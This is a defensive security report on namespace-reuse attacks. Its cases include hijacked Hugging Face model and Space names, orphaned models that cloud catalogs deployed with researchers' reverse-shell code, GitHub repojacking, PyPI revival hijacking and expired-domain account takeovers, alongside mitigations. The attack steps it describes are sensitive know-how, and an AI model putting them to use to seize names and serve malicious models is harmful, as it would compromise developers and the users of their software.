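Legit, a security company, first tested the idea on its own account. It renamed "high-rep-account" to "new-high-rep-account", and the hub redirected requests for the old name. A new account could then take the old name. The attack can therefore work even when the owner stays on the hub and only renames the account.

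Finding real accounts with this weakness was harder because Hugging Face had no public archive of former names. Legit used the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of websites, to collect model names from copies of the hub's model list on several dates. It then requested every model, looked for redirects, and checked whether the accounts behind them had changed their names.

This search found tens of vulnerable accounts. Legit suspected there were many more, since the Wayback Machine had not stored every page. The search also looked only for redirects, so it would have missed accounts that their owners had deleted along with their models.

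The best-known case was ai-forever, an account formerly called sberbank-ai. Its models had more than 250,000 downloads, and Legit was able to take over the old name. When Legit reported the problem, Hugging Face replied that it already had a mechanism for popular namespaces. According to The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, this mechanism automatically retired the old names of the most popular models and datasets after a rename. It had not retired sberbank-ai, so Hugging Face added that name to its blocklist by hand.

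Legit didn't learn whether Hugging Face had improved the mechanism, and a spokesperson declined to comment to The Information. Legit's co-founder Liav Caspi worried that Hugging Face couldn't keep up if it had to retire less popular names manually. Caspi also said the attack could have corrupted hundreds of thousands of apps that relied on ai-forever's models. That figure probably came from the download total, which doesn't show how many apps there were or how many still used the old name.

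### Orphaned references in open-source code

Two years later, Unit 42 started with programs instead of old hub pages. Its researchers searched GitHub for code that uses the usual functions for fetching models from Hugging Face. They extracted the model names and checked whether each owner's account was gone and its name was available.

Unit 42 found thousands of repositories with such names, including popular projects and some belonging to prominent organizations. Both versions of the DentalAI story occurred. Unit 42 didn't publish an exact count or say how many repositories it had searched, so the finding doesn't show what share of projects is exposed.

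Unit 42's count of thousands of projects is compatible with Legit's count of tens of accounts, because many projects can refer to the models of a few departed owners. Unit 42 also included deleted accounts, which Legit's method would have missed.

The names were often in places that a quick review would miss. One popular project used an available name as a default setting, so anyone who ran the program without choosing a model would request that one. Other names appeared in model cards, documentation and example notebooks (documents that combine explanations with runnable code). Unit 42 advises companies to search their code comments as well.

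The risk depends on where the model's name appears. A program can request a model named in a default value every time it starts, while a name in a comment does nothing until somebody copies it. Unit 42 didn't report how many of the references were in code that people still run.

Cloud providers' catalogs contained orphaned names too. The researchers registered some of them and got their own models to run on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

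### Folder names that lead to the hub

A program can also request a name from the hub by accident. The from_pretrained function accepts either a model's name on the hub or the path to a local folder, and a path like checkpoints/some-model has the same owner/model format as a hub name. If a developer shares code that refers to this folder without including it, the function may look for an account called "checkpoints" on Hugging Face.

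Checkmarx found that the account name "checkpoints" was available, although it appeared in a code sample from a Fortune 500 company. The researchers registered it and several similar names to keep attackers from using them. Hugging Face briefly locked one of their accounts for breaking its terms of service, then restored it. Other people had already taken "output", "tmp" and "pretrained", but Checkmarx found no malicious activity under these names.

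A developer can prevent this mistake by writing the folder's path so that it can't be a hub name, for example by starting it with "./", or by setting the function to use only local files. These fixes don't help users of DentalAI/toothfAIry, who want a model from the hub.

### Can strangers still register a released name?

When an owner deletes their Hugging Face account, someone else can reuse its name, at least if Hugging Face hasn't put the name on its blocklist. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Space is My Zone* that the hub allows this, and they recommend that hubs restrict the reuse of important names, as GitHub does by retiring some popular ones.

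The researchers' evidence comes from an attack that reverses the usual roles, since the danger comes from a name's previous holder. The attack targets Spaces, the hub's pages for AI demonstrations and other apps:

1. The attacker guesses that a company will join Hugging Face, registers its likely account name and creates a private Space with a likely title.
2. The attacker obtains an access token for the Space, which is valid for 24 hours, and deletes both the Space and the account.
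3. The company registers the name and creates a Space with the same title.
4. The attacker's token opens the company's Space, because the hub doesn't cancel tokens when a name changes hands.

An attacker can repeat the first two steps to get a new token before the old one expires. The account name is often easy to guess, since 4,329 of the 8,462 organizations with public Spaces had the same name as an organization on GitHub. The title is harder to guess, since only 515 of those organizations' 10,548 Spaces (4.9%) had exactly the same name as one of their GitHub repositories.

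This attack needs only account names that nobody else has used, so it shows that Hugging Face releases deleted names but doesn't test whether the site holds back popular ones. Legit's 2023 correspondence is still the main evidence that it sometimes does. The popularity threshold doesn't appear to be public, and in 2025 this protection didn't stop Unit 42 from registering names that two large cloud catalogs still used. Perhaps it covered renamed accounts but not deleted ones.

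To move a model from one organization to another on Hugging Face, a user needs administrator rights in the first and at least write permission in the second. These rules protect the model during the move, but they don't protect the old owner's name, and Hugging Face's documentation doesn't explain who may register that name afterwards.

The rules for renaming a whole organization are also unclear. In *How to change your username*, a forum thread from mid-2026, a participant who didn't work for Hugging Face searched its documentation and earlier staff replies. The participant found a documented redirect for a single renamed repository but none for a renamed organization, and couldn't find out whether the hub reserves the old name or how long a redirect lasts. Somebody else had asked about organization redirects in June 2026 and received no official answer.

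Another participant in the thread reported that an account can change its name only once. This limits how many old names one account can leave behind, but it doesn't protect any of them.

Hugging Face doesn't appear to have announced a general ban on reusing names since Unit 42's report. Such a ban would affect people with good reasons to reuse one. In December 2024, for example, MaxwellMeyer's company wanted the name PramaLLC for its organization, but MaxwellMeyer had already given that name to a personal account. A staff member renamed the personal account to free the name for the company.

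### Reused web addresses

A deleted Space can leave an orphaned reference even if its owner keeps the account. Hugging Face gives many Spaces their own web address by replacing the slash in the name with a hyphen, so user/space-name and user-space/name both become user-space-name. If both Spaces exist, the hub adds random characters to the newer one's address.

Once the owner deletes the first Space, an attacker who holds the account user-space can create a Space called "name" and receive the old address. Any website that embedded the original Space will then display the attacker's instead, without any change to the website's code.

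Gu and colleagues examined 938,602 Spaces and found that nearly half had names with hyphens. For almost all of those Spaces, at least one unregistered account name could produce the same address. They also saw owners delete 5,069 Spaces over 30 days in spring 2025.

The hundreds of thousands of vulnerable names would matter only if the owner deleted the Space and somebody still linked to it. The researchers found 152 websites that displayed Spaces, and only nine of them still pointed to deleted Spaces whose addresses an attacker could claim. The true number is probably higher, because their search tool couldn't find every website that displayed a Space.

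### What pinning prevents

Pinning a commit stops a stranger's files from replacing the original ones. A repository the stranger builds from scratch won't contain DentalAI's commits, so a program that pinned one of them gets an error. According to Legit, Hugging Face officially recommends pinning for this reason.

An attacker might copy the original repository with its Git history to avoid the error. Hugging Face gives instructions for doing this. The pinned commit would then exist in the attacker's repository, and the download would succeed. The hub's Duplicate button wouldn't work, because it doesn't keep the original commits.

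The pinned program would still receive the original files. The attacker could add malicious files in a later commit, but that commit would have a different hash, so the program wouldn't request it. Putting different files under the old hash would require breaking the hash function.

If users of the transferred toothfAIry pin a commit, they get either a visible error or a harmless download instead of a silent replacement. But if DentalAI deletes its account, requests fail with or without a pinned commit. Unit 42 therefore recommends that companies check important models and keep copies in their own storage, where a change of ownership on the hub doesn't affect them.

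### Where pinning falls short

Specifying a branch or tag instead of a commit hash does not protect against a new owner. A stranger who registers DentalAI can attach the tag "v1.0" to their own version, so a developer who specified that tag might wrongly believe that the model is pinned.

A model's configuration file can also refer to Python code in a second repository under another owner's name, and Transformers runs that code if the user has enabled trust_remote_code. Pinning the model doesn't pin this code. Its version is set separately with code_revision, and without that setting Transformers uses the newest version. If the second owner leaves and a stranger registers the name, a pinned model could run the stranger's code.

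It is unclear how many models are exposed in this way. Siddiq and colleagues found that 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%) contain custom code, but that figure doesn't show how many fetch code from elsewhere.

Pinning is also weaker the first time somebody downloads a model. If a stranger already controls DentalAI, a new user who copies the latest hash from its page will pin the stranger's version. The user needs a hash from before the takeover, perhaps from an old program or the folder name of a colleague's earlier download.

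Developers often use libraries that load models for them. In one such project, Unit 42 found a default setting that used a name anyone could register. Even if developers pin every model in their own code, a library they use may request an unpinned one. They could fix this by changing the library's setting or replacing the model, but only if they knew about the request.

Legit recommended replacing old names with the new ones they redirect to. This works for a transferred or renamed model if done before an attacker takes over the old name, since the attacker doesn't control the new one. Hugging Face suggested to Checkmarx that large organizations use a paid plan with a list of approved models. But if the list contains only names, DentalAI/toothfAIry would still be approved after a stranger had taken it over.

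### Has anyone used the attack?

No public report documents a criminal taking over a departed owner's namespace on a model hub. Legit and Unit 42 describe only their own demonstrations, and Unit 42 removed the malicious code from its models afterwards. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) lists AI Jacking among the ways an attacker might gain users' trust, but it cites Legit's research, not a criminal case.

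The same researchers monitored more than 705,000 models and found 91 malicious ones. Their program looked for dangerous code in the files, so it could detect a harmful model but not determine whether its publisher had taken over someone else's name. An investigator would also need to know who held the name before.

The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried. Criminals may also have had little need to reuse names, since the fake Privacy Filter and Qwen2 models attracted thousands of downloads under newly invented account names. A reused name would suit an attacker targeting particular programs that already request it, and such an attack could produce very few downloads.

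## How did cloud model catalogs come to deploy a researcher's substitute?

Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers and offer catalogs of AI models to run on them, many from Hugging Face. A customer who picks a model gets an endpoint, a server that runs the model and answers requests over a network. The customer may never visit Hugging Face, so they rely on the provider to have the right files. In 2025 Unit 42 got Google's and Microsoft's catalogs to deploy its own models, because both still listed models whose owners had deleted their accounts.

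### Catalogs that copy and catalogs that refer

A provider can download a model once, check it and keep its own copy for customers. Or it can store only the model's name and fetch the files from the hub each time a customer deploys it.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps copies of all SageMaker JumpStart models in its own storage, according to AWS's *Use generative AI foundation models in VPC mode with no internet connectivity*. Deploying one doesn't involve a public hub, so it works even on a network without internet access. If AIOrg deleted its Hugging Face account and a stranger took the name, JumpStart's customers would still receive the copy AWS had made earlier.

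Microsoft's HuggingFace registry, a part of its model catalog that Hugging Face manages, contains references to models on the Hugging Face hub. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, doesn't store the weights of these models, according to *Deploy models from HuggingFace hub to Azure Machine Learning online endpoints*. The customer's endpoint downloads the weights directly from the hub during deployment.

References make it practical to list thousands of models, because the provider doesn't have to store them all or make a new copy after every update. Microsoft says developers update hundreds of models on the hub each day.

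A catalog that uses references is exposed to every change of ownership on the hub. It requests AIOrg/Translator_v1 by name, as any other program would, so after AIOrg leaves, the request can return a stranger's model. The catalog may still show a description and a mark of approval from when AIOrg owned the name.

### The takeover on Google's Vertex AI

Vertex AI is Google's service for building and running AI models, and Model Garden is its catalog. When deploying from the command line, a customer identifies one of Google's own models by name and version, and a Hugging Face model by the owner/model name used on Hugging Face, such as meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-8B.

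Unit 42 checked whether the owners of the Hugging Face models offered in Model Garden still had accounts. Several didn't. Their pages on the hub returned a 404 error, but Google still listed their models as verified.

A green tick beside the model's name meant that Google had verified that the model could run on Vertex AI, but customers could easily have taken it as a judgement of the publisher or the code. Even that check was probably out of date for these models, since their files were no longer on the hub.

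The researchers registered one of the missing owners' names on Hugging Face and created a model with the same name as the original. Their version contained code that opened a reverse shell to a machine they controlled. The code ran when Vertex AI deployed the model. They did not need to break into Google's systems or change its catalog.

The reverse shell gave Unit 42 access to the environment that served the model, a dedicated container with limited scope inside Google Cloud. Unit 42 did not report reaching other customers' models or the rest of the customer's account. An attacker in the same container could probably still have read what users sent to the model and changed its answers.

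### The takeover on Azure AI Foundry

Unit 42 also found several orphaned models in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. It registered one of the available owner names, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell and deployed it through the catalog.

This time the researchers obtained the same permissions as the Azure endpoint. Unit 42 described this as an initial access point into the customer's Azure environment. An attacker with those permissions could do whatever the customer had allowed the endpoint to do, which might include reading the customer's stored files.

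Microsoft's documented rules should have made this harder, because they require supported models to have safetensors weights and not to need trust_remote_code. Unit 42 doesn't explain how its code ran on Azure. Microsoft may have introduced the rules later, or applied them only when a model first entered the catalog, which would have let a replacement avoid them.

A reverse shell also needs a network connection. JumpStart runs its models in containers that can't make or receive network calls, so the same code couldn't have contacted the attacker. This protection doesn't depend on who owns the model, but it wouldn't stop a tampered model from giving bad answers.

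Unit 42 did not report that any outside customer had deployed its models in either demonstration, and it gave no exact number of orphaned listings. These listings were probably a tiny share of Microsoft's catalog, but an attacker needs only one that people still use. The catalog offered more than 10,000 Hugging Face models by May 2025, according to *Microsoft and Hugging Face expand collaboration to accelerate Open-Source AI Innovation* (Sambasivam, 2025).

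### Kaggle's automatic pages

Kaggle, Google's data science site, offers thousands of models from Hugging Face. Unit 42 found several vulnerable to the same attack but did not report taking any over.

Since May 2025, Kaggle has created many of these listings automatically. When someone runs a notebook that refers to a public Hugging Face model, Kaggle creates a page for the model unless it already has one (Hugging Face, 2025). A button on the page gives other users code that loads the model from Hugging Face.

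Kaggle therefore also relies on references, and a model can enter its catalog just because somebody used it.

### What the companies changed

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalog every day for orphaned models and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them on Vertex AI.

Unit 42 also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* and SC Media mention no fix other than Google's scan. Neither Kaggle nor Hugging Face appears to have announced a change in response. Unit 42 wrote that the risk still existed.

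Google separately checks for malware every day using Hugging Face's scanner. If the scanner flags a repository, Google removes the model from its Hugging Face gallery, according to Google Cloud. Models that are only suspicious get a warning, but customers can still deploy them. The scanner might catch a crude substitute from a new owner, but the hub's scanners found nothing wrong with the false Qwen2 models in autumn 2026. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

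Microsoft has partly switched from referencing models on the hub to storing its own copies. In May 2025 Sambasivam announced that the company would store "certain model weights" on Azure. *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry* (vaidyas, 2026) explained that endpoints were still downloading some gated models from the hub in January 2026. Users need the publisher's permission to download these models.

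In July 2026 Hugging Face (2026) described a new collection in Microsoft's catalog, then in preview. Microsoft downloads each model's weights from the hub once, checks them against the model card and stores them on Azure, so endpoints don't need to connect to the hub. Hugging Face presents this as a way to run models on private networks and doesn't mention Unit 42's findings in the announcement.

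An account takeover can't change a copy Microsoft has already made. But a stranger who controls the account before the copy is made can supply both the weights and a matching model card. Hugging Face requires models in its Azure collection to use safetensors and pass the hub's security checks. It also excludes custom code unless someone has reviewed it manually or it comes from a verified organization. None of these rules requires checking whether the account has changed hands, so a stranger could submit a model retrained to give bad answers, and Microsoft might then preserve it as the approved copy.

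Amazon now offers references to models as well as copies of them. Customers of SageMaker HyperPod, a service for running models on a cluster of machines, can load a model directly from Hugging Face by its owner and name. They can also pin the model to a specific commit, according to an AWS article republished by HKU SPACE.

If HyperPod can't find a model, AWS's *Hugging Face Hub model deployment failures* advises the customer to check that the model's page exists on the hub. This helps catch a typing error or a recently deleted account. After a takeover, however, the page would exist again, so the customer would see nothing wrong.

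### The same mistake with machine images

Amazon's customers had a similar problem with Amazon Machine Images (AMIs), ready-made copies of an operating system and other software used to start rented servers. Anyone can publish an AMI, and Datadog Security Labs' *whoAMI* (2025) describes how an attacker could get a company's servers to start from one the attacker had published.

Developers who want the latest version of a system often don't know its image's unique ID, so their programs search for images whose names match a pattern and choose the newest. If a program doesn't specify the owner, the search includes public images from every AWS account. An attacker can then publish a newer image with a matching name, and the developers' next server will run the attacker's software.

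About 1% of the organizations that Datadog monitored were vulnerable. Datadog estimated that the mistake probably affected thousands of AWS accounts.

AWS had made the same mistake. With the agreement of AWS's security team, Datadog published two exact copies of official Amazon images under similar names, then recorded tens of thousands of events showing that AWS's internal systems were using them. Datadog reported the problem on 16 September 2024, and AWS fixed it three days later. AWS said these were non-production systems without access to customer data, and that it found no evidence in its logs that anyone except the researchers had used the technique.

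In December 2024 AWS introduced a setting called Allowed AMIs. A company lists the owners it trusts, and its account can then start servers only from their images or its own. The list identifies owners by 12-digit account number or by groups that AWS defines, such as "amazon", which covers Amazon and other providers that AWS has verified. The setting is off by default, according to AWS News' *Amazon EC2 introduces Allowed AMIs to enhance AMI governance* (2024). An audit mode shows what the rules would block without blocking it.

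Companies have also been able to filter images by name since September 2025 (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Allowed AMIs setting adds new parameters for enhanced AMI governance*, 2025). But AWS's *Control the discovery and use of AMIs in Amazon EC2* recommends combining this filter with a list of owners, because a name alone might not identify an image.

Developer tools provided some protection. In November 2024, Terraform, a program for setting up cloud servers, began warning users who requested the newest image without specifying an owner. Its developers planned to turn the warning into an error.

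The whoAMI attack works while the genuine publisher is still active, but namespace reuse requires the old owner to have given up the name. Both succeed because a program accepts a matching name without checking who owns it.

An owner list like Amazon's works because a stranger can't choose the number of a new AWS account. A list of Hugging Face namespaces wouldn't protect users in the same way, since a stranger can register a released namespace. Google's customers can restrict Model Garden to models they have vetted, but that restriction has the same weakness if it identifies a hub model only by name. A catalog would need to record something a new owner can't acquire, such as a permanent account number that the hub never reassigns.

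### Can a takeover slip between two scans?

Google's daily scan works well for the cases Unit 42 found, in which a name was free and the catalog still listed the model. But someone who takes over a name quickly may be able to avoid the scan. The table shows how this could happen if the scan checks only whether the owner and model exist.

| Time | Event | What Google's catalog shows |
|---|---|---|
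| Monday, 09:00 | The scan finds AIOrg and its model | Verified |
| Monday, 10:00 | AIOrg deletes its account | Verified |
| Monday, 11:00 | A stranger registers AIOrg and recreates the model | Verified |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | The scan finds an owner and a model with the right names | Verified |

The stranger's model could stay in the catalog indefinitely, even after Tuesday's scan, because no scan would find the name vacant. The same would be true of any model whose name a stranger had taken before Google started scanning.

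If owners delete their accounts at random times of day, the next daily scan comes 12 hours later on average. A stranger who recreated the model within an hour of the deletion would finish before the scan 23 times out of 24. A program could watch for deleted accounts, because the catalog and the hub's account pages are public.

Hugging Face doesn't seem to reserve deleted names long enough to prevent such substitutions. The attack on Spaces that Gu and colleagues described depended on a company registering a deleted name before a 24-hour token expired. If Hugging Face kept every released name out of use for more than a day, Google would find the name vacant in at least one of its scans.

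A scan that only tests downloads could also miss transferred models whose old account is gone, because the hub's redirects keep those downloads working. Looking up the account would reveal the problem. Google hasn't published enough detail to show whether its scan does this, or whether it also compares a model's history with an earlier record.

More frequent scans would give an attacker less time, but Google could keep a new owner's files out by pinning the commit it tested. Customers would then have to wait for Google to test and approve a newer commit before they got the developer's updates.

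## What did code registries learn from abandoned names and expired domains?

Code hosts and package registries dealt with abandoned names years before model hubs did. GitHub, like Hugging Face, redirects requests for a renamed account's old addresses until someone else registers the old name and recreates the repository. According to GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024), these redirects can increase the risk of a takeover because they hide the change of address.

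### Counting the names that strangers could take

In 2023 the security company Aqua tried to measure how many old GitHub names were open to this attack. It checked a 1% sample of 125 million repository names from a public archive of GitHub activity in June 2019. *GitHub Dataset Research Reveals Millions Potentially Vulnerable to RepoJacking* reports that 36,983 of the 1.25 million sampled names, or 2.95%, redirected to a new address while the old account name was free.

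Aqua didn't check whether GitHub had blocked any of these names, so an attacker probably couldn't have used all of them. Its estimate of millions of vulnerable repositories also assumes that names from one month in 2019 are typical of everything on GitHub.

The instructions in a Google repository were to copy code from socraticorg/mathsteps, the old address of a company Google had bought in 2018. The redirect still worked, but anyone could have registered socraticorg. Google fixed the instructions after Aqua reported them. Aqua also took over a few names as a test, and its harmless code ran on machines connected to some large companies.

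Go programs are especially exposed because they often import libraries, called modules, directly by their GitHub address. In *Hijackable Go Module Repositories*, Baines counted more than 9,000 module repositories that an attacker could take over because the owner had changed usernames, and more than 6,000 because the owner had deleted the account. Together they supplied over 800,000 module versions. Most of those whose owners had changed usernames had no stars, though, so they would be of little use to an attacker.

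Go also has a central mirror that keeps copies of published versions. A new owner can't overwrite those copies, so a developer is safe until they update to a version the attacker has published.

### GitHub's retired names

GitHub permanently retires a combination of account and repository name if people copied, or "cloned", the repository more than 100 times in the week before the owner renamed or deleted the account. A stranger can still register the old account name but can't create a repository with the retired name under it. GitHub argues that repositories below its thresholds have too few users for an attack to do much damage.

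Clone counts are a poor measure of use, however. Baines's company had a library with more than 170 stars that it used every day, but people had cloned it only 20 times in the previous week. BoostSecurity's *Don't Go with the flaw* points out that the Go mirror may clone a popular module once and then serve it to everyone else.

Schmidt, Gegenhuber and colleagues (2026), in *Supply Chain Insecurity*, used libraries for iPhone apps to test GitHub's rule. They found 236 abandoned addresses that redirected to repositories with at least 100 stars. For each one, they registered the old account and typed the old repository name into GitHub's form without submitting it, so the redirect kept working. GitHub would have accepted 186 of the names (79%). Of all the abandoned names they could have registered, 42 led to projects with more than 1,000 stars.

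Some of these projects may have become popular only after they changed names. GitHub considers a project's popularity in the week before the change, but the old address's value to an attacker depends on how many people use it now.

In 2023 Checkmarx researchers also found a way around the rule. They used a race condition, a flaw that in this case depended on creating a repository and renaming an account at almost the same time. The flaw could have exposed more than 4,000 packages, according to *A new Repojacking attack exposed over 4,000 GitHub repositories to hack* (Paganini, 2023). SecurityWeek noted that the same packages would be vulnerable again if somebody found another way around the rule.

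Hugging Face already retires some popular names after a rename, so the idea also applies to model hubs. A hub could improve on GitHub's version by tracking requests for a name after its owner leaves. Because the hub receives every such request, it could keep the name retired for as long as programs still request it, even if the model was never popular.

A waiting period would help too. GitHub makes a deleted account's name available after 90 days, according to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), a study of directories that list tools for AI models. A wait that long on Hugging Face would give Google's daily catalog scan ample time to detect an abandoned name, but it wouldn't protect programs that nobody checks. The same study found 304 renamed GitHub accounts whose old names an attacker could register to take over tools in the directories.

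### Checking a number instead of a name

Package registries offer some protection against repojacking because publishers have to log in to the registry itself. Packagist, the PHP registry, was an exception because it automatically collected new releases from GitHub. In May 2022 a security researcher took over the old GitHub name hautelook/phpass, and Packagist then distributed the researcher's version. Cloud catalogs that fetch models from Hugging Face by name have the same weakness.

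GitHub recommends that programs of this kind also record the repository's ID, a number that stays the same after a rename. A replacement repository created by a stranger gets a new ID, so a program can detect the takeover by comparing the recorded ID with the current one. The same check would work for cloud model catalogs if hubs provided such an ID.

GitHub recommends that developers pin a commit. Schmidt and colleagues found that only 49 of 5,137 libraries that depended on abandoned GitHub addresses specified a commit hash in any version.

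Many package managers create a lock file, which records the versions a project has installed so that the next installation uses the same ones. The file helps developers who never think about pinning versions, but how well it protects them depends on what it records. CocoaPods, a package manager for iPhone apps, stores a checksum of a library's description but not of its code, so an attacker can change the code without changing the checksum.

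Hugging Face's from_pretrained function doesn't create a lock file, but a lock file for models could record the commit hash that the hub already supplies with each download.

### Deleted packages on PyPI

When a developer deletes a project from PyPI, someone else can register its name immediately. JFrog's *Revival Hijack* describes a test in which JFrog published an empty package from one account, deleted it, and published another under the same name from a second account. The standard installer, pip, showed the second package as an ordinary update and did not warn that the owner had changed.

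In 2024 JFrog counted about 120,000 deleted package names. More than 22,000 remained after it excluded malware and spam and kept only packages that had more than 100,000 downloads or had been active for over six months. Developers were deleting another 309 projects a month on average.

PyPI doesn't let a new owner replace a version that the old owner published. A program that requests exactly version 1.0.0 of a deleted package will get an error, while one that requests the newest version will get the new owner's code. Unpinned requests for models work like requests for the newest version.

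JFrog also registered some of the most downloaded abandoned names and uploaded empty packages under them. In three months, these placeholders were downloaded almost 200,000 times. One package, jaydebeapi3, accounted for 178,359 of those downloads, because the programming tool IntelliJ IDEA was still recommending it five years after it was deleted. The next nine most popular placeholders had about 21,600 downloads combined.

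JFrog thought a malicious package would have run in the vast majority of these cases. That seems too confident, since researchers and automatic tools also download new packages. On the other hand, JFrog gave its placeholders the low version number 0.0.0.1 so that existing users wouldn't receive them as updates. An attacker would choose a high number and reach those users too.

In *Revival Hijacking*, Protsenko later repeated the experiment with 168 deleted names and recorded 32,036 downloads in about a week. The packages displayed an error message that linked to an explanation. Visits to that page rose to eight times their previous level, so at least some of the downloads reached people. PyPI, which doesn't allow such research, disabled Protsenko's accounts.

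Criminals have used the method at least once. On 30 March 2024 the owner deleted pingdomv3, a package for a website monitoring service, after telling users to stop using it. An account called Jinnis took the name almost immediately and uploaded the original code with a higher version number. On 12 April Jinnis added code that checked for Jenkins, a system companies use to build and test software, and ran whatever commands an outside server sent. JFrog's scanner detected the change the same day. The server sent nothing when JFrog tested it, so the intended victims are unknown.

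The attacker's first upload contained nothing harmful, so it would have passed any scan. Someone who takes over a model's name could likewise upload the original weights first, then replace them with harmful ones a few weeks later.

### npm's limits on deletion

npm restricted deletion after an incident in 2016, when the author of left-pad, a small package that many others used, deleted it during a dispute. Projects across the JavaScript world stopped working, as Jia (2017) recalled in *Policy for deleting packages, releases, and artifacts*. npm now generally refuses to delete an established project, and one of its conditions is that no other package in the registry depends on it. A package that stays online keeps its name, so a rule that npm introduced to prevent breakage also prevents most name reuse.

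npm did not let people delete packages that other packages depended on. When somebody published a package called "everything" that depended on every public package on npm, nobody could delete theirs.

In *PEP 763*, Woodruff and Challande (2024) proposed that PyPI users should be able to delete a normal release only within 72 hours of uploading it. After that, they could "yank" it, which hides it from most new users but keeps it available to anyone who requests that exact version. Nine of the 13 registries that *PEP 763* compared already restricted deletion. Woodruff and Challande withdrew the proposal in September 2025 because the formal process for changing Python seemed the wrong place to set PyPI's policy, and PyPI doesn't appear to have adopted the limit since.

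PyPI couldn't copy npm's condition because it has no reliable record of which packages depend on others. A model hub has the same problem because references to its models are scattered through private programs, notebooks and tutorials. A ban on deletion would also be harder to justify for models, because their files can be very large and publishers may need to withdraw them for legal or safety reasons.

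A hub can let an owner delete a model's files and still block anyone else from taking its name. JFrog asked PyPI to adopt this rule for packages. On a model hub, programs that still use the old name would fail with an error instead of loading a stranger's model. People with a good reason to want an unused name would have to ask the hub's staff for it or choose another.

### Expired email domains

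Keeping old packages online creates another problem, because their owners' accounts can still publish new versions. If an owner registered with an email address at a company or personal domain that has since expired, an attacker can buy the domain, set up a mail server and request a password reset. The package keeps its name and its owner, so rules about reusing names don't prevent this attack.

In 2022 an attacker got into the account behind the Python package ctx in this way, according to Briefly's *PyPI Blocks 1,800 Expired-Domain Emails to Prevent Account Takeovers*. That February, Matthew Bryant found that the email domain of a maintainer of the npm package ajv-formats was for sale, and he bought it to test the attack, according to The Hacker Blog's *"Zero-Days" Without Incident* (2022). The package had about five million installations a week.

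In *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) took maintainers' email addresses from 1.63 million npm packages and looked up about 93,000 domains with a domain seller. An automatic search listed 5,346 as available, but 33 of the 50 they checked by hand were not. They then checked the whole list by hand and found 2,818 domains for sale. Maintainers with email addresses at those domains controlled 8,494 packages.

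In 2022, JFrog's *npm package hijacking through domain takeover* found a lower number, 900 maintainers with a domain for sale, or about 0.17% of the total. The number may be lower because npm fixed some accounts after Zahan and colleagues reported their results, or because the methods differed. Both figures could also be too high, because the email addresses in npm's public records may be out of date. According to npm's *Threats and Mitigations*, a package's record keeps the address its maintainer had when it was published.

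Two-factor authentication, which requires a code from a phone or security key as well as a password, stops the attack even after the attacker resets the password. For users who haven't turned it on, npm emails a one-time code at login. This protects against a stolen password but not against this attack, because the attacker receives the email.

CocoaPods was even more exposed because it logs users in through an emailed link instead of a password. Schmidt and colleagues found that 107 of the 8,243 domains in library owners' email addresses were for sale. They bought two of them to keep attackers from taking over three of the affected libraries that appeared most often in apps.

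### Takeovers in 2026

In January 2026, attackers were using expired domains to publish malware on the Snap Store, Canonical's store for Linux software. They took over at least two publishers' accounts, according to *Domain resurrection attacks come to Canonical's Snap Store* (Cimpanu, 2026). The same group had been uploading fake cryptocurrency wallets to the store for about two years. Old accounts made the malware more convincing because users tend to trust publishers with a long history.

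On 14 May 2026 somebody published three malicious versions of node-ipc, a widely used npm package, within a minute. They came from atiertant, one of 12 accounts with permission to publish the package. The account had never published a version of node-ipc before and hadn't published anything for four years. The malware stole passwords, cloud keys and other secrets.

In *node-ipc Compromised*, Carta (2026) found that the domain in atiertant's email address had belonged to a software company that seems to have closed. Somebody registered the domain again on 10 March and set it up to receive email. Carta thinks the attacker most likely got into the account by resetting its password, but didn't see evidence of a reset, and a stolen login could also explain the attack. Carta's company had warned its customers about the account on 29 April, 15 days before the malware appeared, so outsiders could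 see the danger in time.

npm could also have removed atiertant's permission to publish after years of inactivity. A model hub could apply such a rule to organizations, where former employees and collaborators may keep the right to upload long after they have left. It would occasionally inconvenience someone who returned to an old project, but they could ask a colleague to restore their access.

### PyPI's domain checks

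Since June 2025, PyPI has stopped trusting an email address when its domain expires. According to PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025), the owner of an expired domain usually has up to 45 days to renew it at the normal price, then another 30 days to recover it for a higher fee. The domain becomes available to others about five days after that.

PyPI marks an email address as unverified when its domain enters the 30-day recovery period after expiring, and sends no password resets to it after that. It checks each domain every 30 days, which should usually catch an expired one before a stranger can buy it. By August 2025, PyPI had marked more than 1,800 addresses as unverified through these checks, about 1,500 of them in the first batch.

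The same check would probably have protected atiertant's account. The domain expired in January 2025, according to longform.social, so npm could have stopped password resets more than a year before the attack. (That account puts the domain's new registration in May 2026, while Carta gives a precise date in March.)

PyPI's check doesn't detect the sale of a domain that hasn't expired. An attacker might also persuade PyPI's staff to restore access to an account by offering proof from other services that use the same email address. Two-factor authentication partly protects against these attacks, and PyPI requires it for every account that has been active since the start of 2024.

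PyPI has also limited what an attacker can do with a stolen account. It no longer accepts new files for a release more than 14 days old, so the attacker has to publish a new version, which developers with a lock file won't receive automatically. This rule would be hard to apply to a model hub, where publishers normally update "main" instead of issuing separate releases.

Hugging Face could easily adopt the domain check, since it has its users' email addresses. None of these measurements covers accounts on a model hub, so they don't show what share of publishers there have expired domains. That share could differ a lot from npm's.

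### Organizations tied to a domain

Expired domains also put organizations on Hugging Face at risk, because an email address at a company's registered domain can be enough to join. Suppose AIOrg closes and its domain expires. A stranger who buys the domain could create an email address there and join the organization without resetting anyone's password. They could then change AIOrg's models if the organization lets new members upload.

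Maven Central, the main registry for Java software, checks once that a publisher controls a domain, then lets them use the matching namespace indefinitely. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) found that 4,842 of 31,853 namespaces (15.2%) had outlasted the domain registration behind them. In 214 cases, new versions appeared after somebody had registered the domain again.

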